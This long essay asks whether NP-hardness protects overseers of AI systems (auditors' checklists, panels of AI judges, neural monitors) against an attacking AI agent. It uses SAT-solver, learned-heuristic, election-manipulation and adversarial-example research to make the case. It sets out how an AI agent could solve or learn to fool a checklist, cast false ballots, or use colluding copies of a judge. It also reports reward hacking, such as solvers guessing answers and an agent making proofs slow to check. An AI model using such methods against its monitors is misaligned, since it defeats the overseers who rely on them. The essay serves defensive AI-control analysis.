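Making a formula longer can even make it easier to solve. In *On Structure-Aware SAT Solving* (2026), Kissat needed 41 hours to show that one formula, based on a random one, had no solution. After the researchers added a relatively small number of carefully chosen clauses, which did not affect whether a solution existed, Kissat needed 4.1 seconds. But finding helpful clauses can be slow. For one circuit formula, their program was still generating clauses when it reached a 24-hour limit, after which Kissat needed half a second.

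### Testing an overseer's checklist

A company's checklist probably resembles a circuit more than a random formula, because auditors tend to write checks for one department at a time, reuse old rules and keep related choices together. An attacker that knows the checks could run one of the competition's solvers on them, since all of those solvers are open source. Even a checklist with thousands of choices might then delay the attacker for only a few seconds.

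But the company can't assume its checklist is easy to solve either. About a fifth of the 766 circuits led to exponential growth, although their formulas looked much like the easy ones. The only reliable way to find out is to run several solvers on the actual checklist, and on larger and smaller versions to see how the time grows. If a solver quickly finds a theft that passes, the checklist is not a computational barrier. Timeouts on every solver are weaker evidence that it is one, because symmetry breaking or a few extra clauses might cut the solving time from hours to seconds.

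Solver running times are fairly predictable for formulas from a single source, so results on auditors' old checklists may also indicate how long a solver will take on their next one.

Structure also lets the auditors ask a solver to prove that no theft passes, which was not feasible for large random checklists. Competition solvers must back up such answers with certificates that a separate program can check. Codel and colleagues report that in 2025 the best sequential solver on unsatisfiable formulas solved 161 of them. Such a certificate would make the checklist safe without relying on hardness, provided that the auditors have defined theft precisely and that the purchasing software applies every rule in the formula.

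## How well do learned heuristics solve NP-hard problems?

People wrote most of the heuristics in modern SAT solvers by hand, over several decades. A learned attacker gets its heuristics from practice, which can happen in two ways. In neural combinatorial optimisation, a trained network produces a solution or guides the search for one. In the other approach, a language model writes an ordinary program, tests it on many instances and keeps rewriting it. The two approaches have had very different results, so the failures of neural networks on routing problems are weak evidence about an agent that can write code.

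### Networks that produce solutions

Researchers usually start with the travelling salesman problem. The attention model, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling published in 2019, builds a tour one city at a time:

1. An encoder network turns each city's coordinates into a list of numbers. It then updates each list several times using the lists of the other cities, so that the numbers also reflect where the city lies relative to the rest.
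2. A decoder compares these lists with a summary of the unfinished tour, including its first and latest cities, and gives every unvisited city a score.
3. The model converts the scores into probabilities. If three cities remain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model moves to the likeliest city, or picks one at random with these probabilities.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has visited every city, and then returns to the start.

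Training doesn't require examples of good tours. It samples a tour of length L from the model and compares L with b, the length of a tour by an earlier version of the model that always picks the most likely next city. Training then makes the choices in the sampled tour more probable if L is less than b, and less probable if L is greater. An attacker could learn in the same way, using the overseer's verdict in place of tour length.

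DIFUSCO, which Zhiqing Sun and Yiming Yang published in 2023, makes a provisional decision about all the links between cities at once. It uses diffusion, a technique behind many image generators:

1. For each training map, another solver supplies a good tour. Every possible link gets a 1 if the tour uses it and a 0 if not.
2. The training procedure flips some of these values at random, from a few of them up to so many that no trace of the tour remains. The network learns to recover the original values from the corrupted ones and the map.
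3. On a new map, the network starts from random values and cleans them up over a number of rounds, for example 50. The result is a probability for each link.
4. A greedy procedure adds promising links one by one, skipping any that would give a city a third link or close the loop too early.
5. A simple heuristic called 2-opt then improves the tour. It removes two links and reconnects the pieces the other way round whenever that is shorter. If a tour of the four corners of a square crosses itself, 2-opt replaces the two diagonals with sides and cuts the length from 4.83 sides to 4.

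Only steps 2 and 3 use a neural network. The last two steps are conventional code that ensures the output is a valid tour.

### The FrontierCO tests

Early studies of neural routing commonly used maps of at most 100 cities. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 learned solvers on eight problems, including travelling salesman maps of up to 10 million cities. Three of the solvers were agents in which a language model wrote the program. Most of the test instances came from competitions and public collections. They were divided into an easy set, which the best conventional solvers can now handle well, and a hard set, whose instances are still open or take a great deal of computation. Every solver had one hour per instance on one processor core, and the neural solvers also had a graphics card.

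The researchers scored solutions by the primal gap. If a solution costs c and the best known solution costs c*, the gap is

|c − c*| / max(|c|, |c*|)

If the best known tour is 100 km, a tour of 110 km has a gap of 9 per cent and a tour of 200 km has a gap of 50 per cent. A solver that finds no valid solution in time is given a gap of 100 per cent.

LEHD, one of the neural solvers, had a previously reported gap of only 0.72 per cent on a standard travelling salesman benchmark. In FrontierCO, its average gap was 10 per cent on the easy set and 77 per cent on the hard set. The 0.72 per cent figure uses a different definition, dividing the extra length by the best length, but the two definitions nearly agree for such a small gap. The 77 per cent doesn't measure tour length alone, because it includes maps on which LEHD produced no tour at all. LEHD adds one city at a time, so the largest map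 would have taken it 10 million steps, far more than it could complete in an hour.

DIFUSCO's tours on the hard set averaged 69 per cent longer than the best known tours, with a standard deviation of 46 points. It would get those figures if it failed completely on 13 of the 19 maps, with each failure counted as 100 per cent, and came within about 2 per cent of the best known tour on the other six. If so, its main problem was running out of time or memory, not producing poor tours.

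Feng and colleagues attribute much of the decline to distribution shift, meaning that the test instances differ from the training instances. Earlier studies typically trained a network on random maps of one size and tested it on more maps of the same kind. The maps in FrontierCO vary widely in size and structure.

The table gives the average gap on the hard set. For the learned solvers, it shows the result of whichever one did best on each problem, which slightly overstates their performance.

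| Problem | Conventional solver | Best neural solver | Best program by a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent set | 2.7% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Dominating set | 0.6% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Travelling salesman | 2.9% | 21.3% | 32.0% |
| Vehicle routing | 6.7% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Facility location | under 0.1% | 55.4% | 7.4% |
| Choosing depots of limited capacity | 0.3% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Job scheduling | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
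| Steiner tree (cheapest network joining given points) | 0.5% | 13.1% | 5.8% |

The conventional solver did best in every row except vehicle routing, where a program written with a method called FunSearch did slightly better. On the easy set, another program written by a language model beat the conventional solver for independent set (1.3 per cent versus 1.5 per cent). The comparison favours the conventional solver for dominating set and facility location, because the "best known" solutions to those problems came from running it for two hours.

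As in the knapsack example, an attacker may not need the best solution. The best neural scheduler took about a minute on a typical hard instance and came within 1 per cent of the best known schedule, while the conventional solver used the full hour. Where conventional solvers are better, the attacker can use those instead.

The neural networks improved the weaker methods they were built on. On the easy travelling salesman maps, 2-opt alone had a gap of 20.1 per cent, and DIFUSCO, which builds on it, had a gap of 4.2 per cent. But LKH-3, a conventional solver, had a gap of 0.03 per cent. The networks weren't faster either. On a map of 18,512 cities, LKH-3 in its fast mode came within 1.2 per cent of the best tour in 5 seconds, while DIFUSCO took over four minutes to come within 31 per cent.

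Another experiment suggests that success on maps may not carry over to checklists. Feng and colleagues trained one neural network on Steiner tree problems with points in a plane and another on graphs without such geometry. The first quickly learned which extra points a good tree would use, but the second made no progress. A checklist has no map on which nearby choices belong together, so this kind of network might have trouble learning to fool it.

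### The dispute over greedy algorithms

Suppose some pairs of fake invoices conflict, meaning they would look suspicious together, and the purchasing agent wants to submit as many invoices as possible without including such a pair. This is the independent set problem. A greedy algorithm picks the invoice with the fewest conflicts, discards those that conflict with it, and repeats.

In 2022, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber reported that a graph neural network could match or beat existing solvers on NP-hard problems such as finding the largest independent set. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi responded that a greedy algorithm found much better independent sets on the same type of sparse random network, and ran about 10,000 times faster on networks with a million points. They also objected that claims for neural solvers often lacked tests on really hard instances.

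Schuetz and colleagues replied that sparse networks are unrepresentative and that greedy algorithms should do well on them. They presented better results from their own method and pointed to denser, harder instances on which neural networks had beaten greedy algorithms. The FrontierCO results support part of each side's case. On its hard independent-set instances, which come from difficult satisfiability problems, the best neural solver came within about 5 per cent of the best known solutions, but the leading conventional solver's gap was half as large.

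### Language models that write the solver

FunSearch, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, keeps a database of programs and their scores. It picks an earlier program, asks a language model for a similar but better one, runs the result and adds it to the database if it works. It is more likely to pick programs with high scores.

One of FunSearch's early successes was in bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few equal-sized bins as possible. The standard Best-Fit rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch found a rule that does this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leaves a larger space that a later item can use. Whether this helps depends on which sizes usually arrive, so the rule exploits a regularity in the instances FunSearch used to develop it.

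AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, works on whole code files of up to several hundred lines. Google has used a heuristic from AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, and reported that it recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. Learned heuristics suit this task because the data centres face similar assignment problems every day.

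Yu and colleagues extended the approach to entire SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition and ran for 70 cycles. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code. The new solver had to compile, solve 115 simple formulas, and then pass tests in which separate programs checked its answers. If it passed, 800 computers took about an hour to run it on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, and the models received the results for the next cycle.

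Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles. By about cycle 50, the solver beat the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 formulas. The more important test used the 400 formulas from 2025, which had played no part in the solver's development. The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of them. On the same machines, the competition winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331.

Yu and colleagues describe both of those rivals as human-designed. However, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, point out that the developers of the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also used language models to optimise it. The runner-up is therefore a fairer comparison with human design. AE-Kissat-MAB did especially well on formulas that have a solution, which are the ones an attacker cares about. In the SAT Competition's official ranking for these, it solved 173 and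 the runner-up solved 163.

SATLUTION needed firm rules from its human designers. In an early trial of 20 cycles without them, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some versions stopped early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable. The full system automatically rejected wrong answers, so this kind of cheating did not help.

Other systems adapt a solver to one type of problem. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoModSAT, a system in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrites seven functions of a clause-learning solver, with a limit of 50 requests to the model. For example, AutoModSAT produced a new rule for restarts. The solver abandons all its current choices if recent conflicts are more than 20 per cent harder than the long-run average, and keeps some of them if recent conflicts are only slightly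 harder.

PAR-2 measures a solver's performance by its average solving time, counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that takes 1,000 seconds on each of three formulas and fails on a fourth scores 3,250. Across 11 sets of formulas, AutoModSAT improved this score by about 40 per cent over its starting solver and 30 per cent over leading solvers. Sun and others' earlier system, AutoSAT, beat the leading solver Kissat and its tuned versions on only 4 of 19 sets.

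AutoModSAT lost badly on one set of problems, based on a mathematical puzzle. Kissat did much better on that set when ordinary parameter tuning switched off two simplification steps, but those switches were outside the seven functions that the model could edit, so it could not make the same change.

### A separate solver for every family

By September 2026, a coding agent could write a specialised solver from scratch for an average of $37. Green and colleagues took 189 families of formulas, each from one source or generator, and gave an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol 80 per cent of the formulas in each family. The agent had two hours of working time and up to ten test submissions, and it took an hour and a half on average.

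On formulas it had not seen, the specialist beat the comparison solver in 121 of the 189 families. For each family, the comparison solver was whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the training formulas. The geometric mean improvement in PAR-2 was a factor of 12, or 5 if the time to check the answers is included. More than a hundred of the researchers' prototypes also went into a general solver that won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, but not the competition overall.

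Many specialists worked out which problem the formula encoded and solved that problem directly. One recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved by counting that there were more rooks than rows. Plain clause learning can't use that argument, which is why it fails on the pigeonhole formulas. An attacker facing a checklist about payments and managers could likewise write a program that reasons about them directly.

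The specialists didn't need to do well on the other families. Only 27 of them attempted more than half of those families, and the rest usually answered "unknown".

Specialisation also caused the worst failure. One family had a single formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, and by chance it was in the test set. The specialist had not been trained on any such formula, and its score was 10,000 times worse than its rival's with that formula included, but 14 times better without it. In other families, specialists did well on shuffled formulas. A company could therefore disguise its checklist by renaming and reordering the choices, but this might work only until the attacker had practised on disguised checklists.

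The agents' scores did not include the time needed to verify answers. For one family, an agent found a quick way to produce proofs that were slow to check. Its solver was 917 times better than the rival when only solving time counted, but almost four times worse when checking time was included. If an AI system's reward ignores the overseer's time, the system may learn to use a lot of it.

### What an attacker needs in order to learn

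All these systems practised on instances that resembled the ones they later faced. Learning theory explains why that helps. Suppose the purchasing agent has K candidate heuristics and tries each on N past checklists. If each checklist is an independent draw from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the trial can be. For any one heuristic, the probability that its success rate in the trial differs from its true success rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For K heuristics, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most K times as large. With 95 per cent confidence, then, every measured rate is within

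ε = √(ln(40K) / 2N)

of the truth. With 1,000 heuristics and 60 checklists, which is five years of monthly ones, the margin is 30 percentage points. With 10,000 checklists, it is 2.3 points.

NP-hardness does not appear in this formula, so the agent can reliably identify a heuristic that works on the company's checklists even if the general problem has no efficient algorithm. But the formula doesn't guarantee that any of the candidates works. If the checklists encoded a good cipher, the agent would probably learn only that all 1,000 candidates had failed.

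Ordinary training gives an AI system far more practice than five years of monthly checklists would. The same overseer may grade many thousands of its outputs on similar tasks. If the developer then uses that overseer, or a close copy, to supervise the finished system, the system faces a distribution it trained on. The system has less opportunity to learn about an overseer that the developer kept out of training, although overseers built in similar ways may share weaknesses.

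The kind of feedback also affects what gets learned. SATLUTION concentrated on proving that formulas had no solution when its score was mainly the number of formulas solved. After its developers added the runtime score PAR-2 and a breakdown by time, it shifted towards finding solutions quickly. Feng and colleagues give a related explanation for the uneven results of their language-model agents. They think the models could combine many known heuristics but couldn't reliably tell which would work without testing them. The agents used o4-mini, a 2025 model, and newer models may be better at judging heuristics.

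An attacker that knows the checklist can test plans against it without submitting them, and learn from the results. If it can only test plans by submitting them, and nearly all of them fail, it may have nothing to learn from. It could practise on easier checklists first, if those were similar enough for the skill to transfer.

Sun, Ye and colleagues found that their solvers transferred well to new formulas from the same domain but poorly to other domains. Replacing the auditors, or having several teams write checks independently, might make an attacker's learned heuristics transfer poorly too. Small revisions to last year's checklist probably wouldn't, given that SATLUTION's improvements carried over from one year's competition to the next even though the organisers chose new formulas.

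### Searching for instances that defeat a heuristic

An overseer can use the same tools against the attacker's heuristics. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to look for instances on which standard heuristics do badly. The language model wrote programs that generate instances, and each program scored higher the worse the heuristic did on its instance. The researchers then simplified the best programs by hand, worked out the pattern behind them and proved what they could.

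One of their targets was the Best-Fit rule for bin packing when items arrive in random order. A small case of their construction has six items that each fill 1/6 of a bin and seven that each fill 1/7. The best packing uses two bins, one for each kind of item. The items fill these two bins exactly, and a mixed bin can never be exactly full, so a single mixed bin forces the use of a third. Best-Fit avoids mixing only if the first six items to arrive are all of the same kind, which happens in 8 of the 1,716 equally likely orders of the two kinds. It therefore uses 2.995 bins on average, about 1.498 times the minimum.

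With more items of the same two kinds of sizes, the ratio approaches 1.5. The worst ratio anyone had previously proved was 1.3. An ordinary local search, which makes small random changes to a list of numbers, reached 1.478, but its 13 item sizes had no obvious pattern that a person could extend.

The difference was much larger for a method that lists the best trade-offs between value and weight in the knapsack problem. Nikoleit and colleagues looked for inputs that make an intermediate list much longer than the final one, so that the method does a lot of unnecessary work. Local search found an input with a ratio of 1.93, and FunSearch found one with a ratio of 647. After simplifying FunSearch's program, they proved that the ratio can grow faster than any polynomial. They also improved considerably on the earlier bounds for two other problems.

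An auditor could run such a search with a copy of the attacker, or a similar model, and look for checklists for which that model rarely finds a passing plan. This would supply some of the hard instances that the argument from NP-hardness assumes exist. Each checklist would also have to accept honest purchases, so the search would need to score that too.

This protection might not last. The bin-packing example is hard for Best-Fit, but a program that first sorts the items by size solves it immediately. A checklist that defeats today's attacker may also be easy for an attacker that uses a different method. Once the company uses such checklists, an attacker in training can practise on them. The auditors would have to repeat the search each time the attacker improved, and they would need access to an attacker at least as capable as the real one.

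The auditors can also add a specialised solver to the ones they run on their own checklist. Each specialised solver costs $37, so a company can afford a new one every time it revises the checklist, but anyone else who knows the rules can afford one too.

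## Has NP-hardness protected elections from manipulation?

Voting theorists proposed NP-hardness as a defence against manipulation in 1989 and have been testing it ever since. In an election, the attacker is a voter who manipulates the result by submitting a false ranking of the candidates to get a winner they like better. An overseer can face the same problem if it is a panel that decides by vote.

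### A profitable false ballot

Suppose the company asks five AI judges to rank four suppliers, A to D. It uses the Borda count, which gives a supplier 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. The fifth judge is a copy of the purchasing agent, and supplier B is its accomplice. This judge's true ranking is B, A, C, D.

| Supplier | Points from the other four judges | Total with the honest ballot B, A, C, D | Total with the false ballot B, C, D, A |
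| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | **13** | 11 |
| B | 9 | 12 | **12** |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the fifth judge votes honestly, A wins. If it instead ranks A last of the four, A loses two points and B wins.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that changing the voting rule can't fully prevent manipulation. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) states it for rules that take a ranking from every voter and pick a single winner. If at least three candidates can win, and the rule doesn't just follow one fixed voter's ranking, then in some cases a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting between two candidates, where nobody can gain by voting for the candidate they like less.

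### NP-hardness as a deterrent

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989) that computational difficulty could protect elections despite the theorem. There may be a false ballot that would get a voter a better result, but the voter can't use it if finding it takes too much computation.

They first showed that many common rules give no such protection. Under the Borda count, a manipulator who knows the other votes can fill in the ballot from the top. The fifth judge puts B first, which gives B 12 points. Putting A second would give A 13, so the judge puts C second. Putting A third would tie A with B, so the judge puts D third and A last. With m candidates, this method takes at most about m² checks, although there are m! possible ballots.

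The procedure fails for a rule called second-order Copeland, versions of which chess federations use. It compares candidates head to head and breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate has beaten. Moving one candidate up the ballot can therefore help a rival who has beaten that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete by turning a restricted kind of 3-SAT formula into an election:

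1. Each variable x becomes two candidates, "x" and "not x". The other votes leave them tied head to head, so the manipulator's ballot decides which of them wins.
2. Each clause becomes a candidate who has beaten the candidates for its three literals. In the tie-break, this clause candidate is three points behind the manipulator's favourite, and gains a point for each of those three who wins the contest in step 1.
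3. A clause candidate therefore catches up with the favourite only if all three win.
4. If a literal counts as true when its candidate loses, the favourite wins outright exactly when every clause contains a true literal.

Bartholdi and colleagues would have preferred a rule that was dependably hard to manipulate, as a good cipher is hard to break, but they thought the complexity theory of the time could not prove that a rule had this property. They relied instead on practical experience that NP-hard problems are difficult. They also granted that real elections might be small or regular enough to be easy to manipulate, and that effective heuristics would make their idea less useful in practice.

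Two years later, *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting* (Bartholdi and Orlin, 1991) extended the result to a rule that countries use. The single transferable vote (STV) eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to its next choice, and repeats until someone has a majority. Ireland elects its president this way. With a single winner, STV is also called instant runoff.

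Their proof requires the number of candidates to grow without limit. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that with m candidates, a single voter has only m! ballots to consider, which is 24 for four candidates and 720 for six. A program can try them all when there are few candidates.

### Millions of easy elections

For larger elections, *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) uses a program that either finds a ballot that lets one voter elect a chosen candidate or proves that no such ballot exists. The program improves on an earlier algorithm whose worst-case running time grows as 1.62ᵐ, where m is the number of candidates. For 128 candidates, 1.62ᵐ is more than 10²⁶.

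The actual searches were far shorter. With 128 candidates, 128 voters and completely random votes, the program examined about 159,000 positions on average and finished in three minutes on a desktop computer of the time. When the number of voters was fixed, each extra candidate lengthened the search by only about 0.8%, so 100 extra candidates slightly more than doubled it. The search grew faster when the number of voters also increased, from 963 positions with 64 candidates and 64 voters to about 159,000 with 128 of each.

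Manipulation was also easy to compute with real votes. Walsh sampled ballots from a university hiring committee and from ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft.

Unlike random 3-SAT, these elections had no sharp threshold with hard instances around it. As the number of voters rose, the chance that one of them could change the result fell smoothly. Searches took longest in elections with many voters and many candidates, where a manipulator had very little chance of success. An attacker who gave up on the hard cases would therefore miss few chances to change the result.

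Walsh also studied the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. If votes have different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, a coalition can face an NP-hard problem with only three candidates. To elect A when B and C are level, it may have to split its voting weight almost exactly evenly between vetoing B and C. Walsh did find hard instances when the other votes were highly correlated and left the election hung, but adding one voter whose vote was independent of the rest made the problem easy.

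In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, an overview of this work, Walsh (2010) reported that almost all of the many millions of elections were easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe. No ballot would have worked in the safe elections, so their safety did not depend on such a ballot being hard to find.

### How often must manipulation be possible?

These experiments leave open whether someone could design a rule that is usually hard to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, argued that no sensible rule would be, because one simple procedure works against nearly all of them:

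1. Pick any ballot and calculate who would win.
2. For each other candidate in turn, try a ballot with that candidate first and the original winner last.
3. Stop when the winner changes.

In the Borda example, the honest ballot elects A, and the first ballot with B on top and A at the bottom elects B. With four suppliers, the procedure needs at most four trials.

The procedure is certain to work when the manipulators can make exactly two candidates win and the election is weakly monotone. Weak monotonicity means that if the manipulators can make a candidate win at all, ranking that candidate first and a rival last doesn't make the rival win. If both conditions hold in 90 per cent of manipulable elections, the procedure succeeds in at least 90 per cent of them, whatever the distribution of votes. The only other requirement is that the voting rule is quick to run.

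Conitzer and Sandholm tested the two conditions for common voting rules on 1,000 manipulable elections per setting. With three candidates, one manipulator and moderately varied votes, the share of elections that met both conditions approached 100 per cent for every rule as the number of voters grew. With completely random votes, it still exceeded 70 per cent. The share was lower when five manipulators faced a small electorate, because a large coalition can often make any candidate win.

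Other researchers have studied how rare manipulable elections can be. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proves that they can't be extremely rare when there are three candidates. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proves a similar theorem for four or more candidates under neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz then removed the assumption of neutrality.

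All three theorems assume that each voter's ranking is completely random and independent of the others. In the table, n is the number of voters, k is the number of candidates, and ε measures how far the rule is from exceptions such as dictatorship.

| Theorem | Candidates | Must the rule be neutral? | Minimum share of elections that some voter can manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | no | a very small constant × ε⁶ / n |
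| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | yes | ε² / (10⁴ n³ k³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | no | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶) |

The theorem for three candidates has no direct bearing on computational hardness, since a voter can easily try all six ballots. The other two theorems are relevant because they cover any number of candidates and their bounds shrink only polynomially. They also show that a crude attack, in which a randomly chosen voter shuffles four neighbouring candidates on the ballot, succeeds with a probability that shrinks only polynomially. Hardness therefore can't completely prevent voters from finding manipulations under any rule that is far from the exceptions.

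For a particular panel, however, these bounds guarantee almost nothing. With five judges and four suppliers, the guaranteed share of manipulable elections is at most about one in 10¹⁸⁶ under the bound of Mossel and Rácz, and about one in 10²⁴ under the bound for neutral rules. The true shares may be far higher, and Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best constants. But a polynomial bound by itself doesn't show that an attack on a given panel is practical.

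Friedgut and colleagues gave two further reasons why the theorems don't settle the question. Real votes are far from random, and perhaps only a small share of voters can find a manipulation efficiently.

### Networks that learn to manipulate

In all this work, the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, studied manipulators that know much less. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network voted on behalf of one voter, while everyone else voted honestly. It received numbers for how much its voter liked each candidate, and one of six kinds of information about the votes:

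- how many voters put each candidate first;
- the order of the candidates by first places, without the numbers;
- who would win if everyone voted honestly;
- which candidate in each pair a majority prefers;
- the same, with the majorities ranked by size;
- the exact size of each majority.

The network output a probability for every possible ballot. Although it had only limited information when it voted, the researchers used the complete votes in each practice election to work out which ballots were best. They then trained the network to give those ballots more probability, which took about 600 rounds on average.

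They measured the profit from a ballot as the improvement over honest voting, divided by the difference in value between the voter's favourite and least favourite outcomes. If the fifth judge values B at 1, A at 0.6 and D at 0, getting B instead of A is a profit of 0.4. For comparison, they calculated the average profit of an ideal manipulator, who sees all the votes and always casts the best ballot.

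The Borda count was highly manipulable. Fairly small networks could learn to manipulate it knowing only which candidate in each pair had a majority. Instant runoff was quite resistant, even though the ideal manipulator gained more under it than under some of the other methods. The two least manipulable methods overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and a newer, related method called Split Cycle.

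NP-hardness does not seem to explain this, even though instant runoff is NP-hard to manipulate and the Borda count, for a single voter, is not. These elections had at most 720 possible ballots, and the ideal manipulator profited from manipulating instant runoff without difficulty. Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is also NP-hard to manipulate, yet networks learned to manipulate it profitably under two of the three ways of generating votes.

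The classification also depends on details, such as how ties are broken, that matter little in such small elections. According to Conitzer and Walsh, manipulating Minimax takes polynomial time if ties are broken in a fixed order, but getting the best expected result is NP-hard if they are broken at random, as they were in these experiments.

### Keeping the other votes secret

Lack of information is a better explanation for the resistance of instant runoff. Suppose a panel of 11 judges uses it to choose among three suppliers. One judge prefers C, then B, then A, and knows that majorities prefer B to A, B to C, and A to C. Both of these panels fit that description:

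| Votes | First panel | Second panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other judges who rank A, B, C | 4 | 5 |
| Other judges who rank B, A, C | 3 | 1 |
| Other judges who rank C, B, A | 3 | 4 |
| Winner if the last judge honestly ranks C, B, A | A | A |
| Winner if the last judge falsely ranks B, C, A | **B** | A |

In the first panel, the false ballot saves B from elimination in the first round. C is eliminated instead, and C's supporters then elect B. In the second panel, B is eliminated whether or not the ballot is false. The judge can't distinguish the two panels using only the majorities, because the result depends on the order of elimination.

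Withholding information can protect an overseer, but how much it helps depends on the voting rule. It did little to protect the Borda count. Even under instant runoff, networks given only the winner of an honest vote gained 30 to 40 per cent as much as the ideal manipulator. The same information was almost no help against Minimax and Split Cycle. A company that kept its panel's votes secret would also have to consider what the announced results reveal.

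Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, showed that secrecy can also make manipulation hard in the worst case, since incomplete information makes it intractable under many common rules. The networks' results are more relevant evidence because the networks had to succeed on average in elections like those they were trained on.

These failures are limited evidence, though, because the networks were simple and each was trained for a fixed number of voters and candidates. A more capable attacker might do more with the same information. The networks achieved a smaller share of the ideal profit as the number of candidates rose from three to six, but the method could not handle more than six.

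If the judges are publicly available language models, an attacker may also be able to reconstruct the missing votes by running copies of the models on the same proposals. Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that the manipulator knows everything because they thought a defender should make the most conservative assumption. That is still good advice for a company whose judges an attacker can copy.

### Panels of AI judges

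Holliday and colleagues studied elections that are about the right size for a panel of AI judges. At that size, a judge that knows the other votes can try every ballot, so NP-hardness is no obstacle. Language models might also find a good false ballot without running a program. The benchmark *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests this by giving a model its true preferences, the other ballots and the voting rule, and asking it either to vote honestly or to get the best winner it can.

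However, many panels only accept or reject an output. With two outcomes, majority voting gives no judge a reason to vote against its own preference. This doesn't make the panel safe, because a judge that prefers the theft to succeed is voting honestly when it votes to accept it.

An attacker outside the panel also doesn't need to manipulate a ballot if it can fool a majority of the judges. Suppose each of five judges has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a particular theft. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three accept it is less than 1 per cent. If all five are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, that chance is 10 per cent.

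Copies of a judge are also a problem when judges rank several options, because the copies can act as a coalition. In Walsh's STV experiments, a coalition that cast identical ballots could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time once its size reached the square root of the number of other voters. Against 64 other judges, that would be eight copies.

The company could instead choose a rule under which false ballots never help, however much computing power a judge has. Conitzer and Sandholm describe one that picks two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. But a supplier that would beat each of its three rivals head to head wins only half the time under this rule, because it has to be one of the two drawn.

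Another option is to train the voting rule itself. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) proposes a neural network that picks winners and is trained alongside a second network that votes strategically. Such a rule might hold up well against the strategies used in training, but not necessarily against new ones.

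## Has NP-hardness protected neural classifiers from attack?

Many overseers, such as AI judges, safety filters and monitors, are neural networks. Researchers have tried to fool neural networks for more than a decade, mostly with altered images, and have proved that finding such an alteration is NP-complete. Classifiers are therefore one of the closest available tests of whether NP-hardness protects overseers.

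### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives a different answer. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define it for a classifier f, an input x and a limit ε as an input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. A common choice is the largest change to any single component. In an image whose colour values run from 0 to 255, a limit of 2 lets the attacker change every value, but none by more than 2 steps. The decision boundary is where the classifier's answer changes, so an attack can succeed only if the boundary is within ε of x.

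The limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same. An attacker facing an overseer often has more freedom. The purchasing agent can submit any plan that steals the money, even one that looks nothing like its original plan. A network that resists small changes could still accept such a plan.

### Building a checklist out of a network

The hardness proof is about ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network adds up its inputs with certain weights and replaces a negative result with zero, which is written ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). These units can compute any logical formula. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a construction that can be applied to the purchasing checklist. Take the check (¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₁₂ ∨ x₃₁), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network first counts the true literals:

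s = (1 − x₇) + (1 − x₁₂) + x₃₁

It then calculates ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these results over all checks is the number of checks the plan passes.

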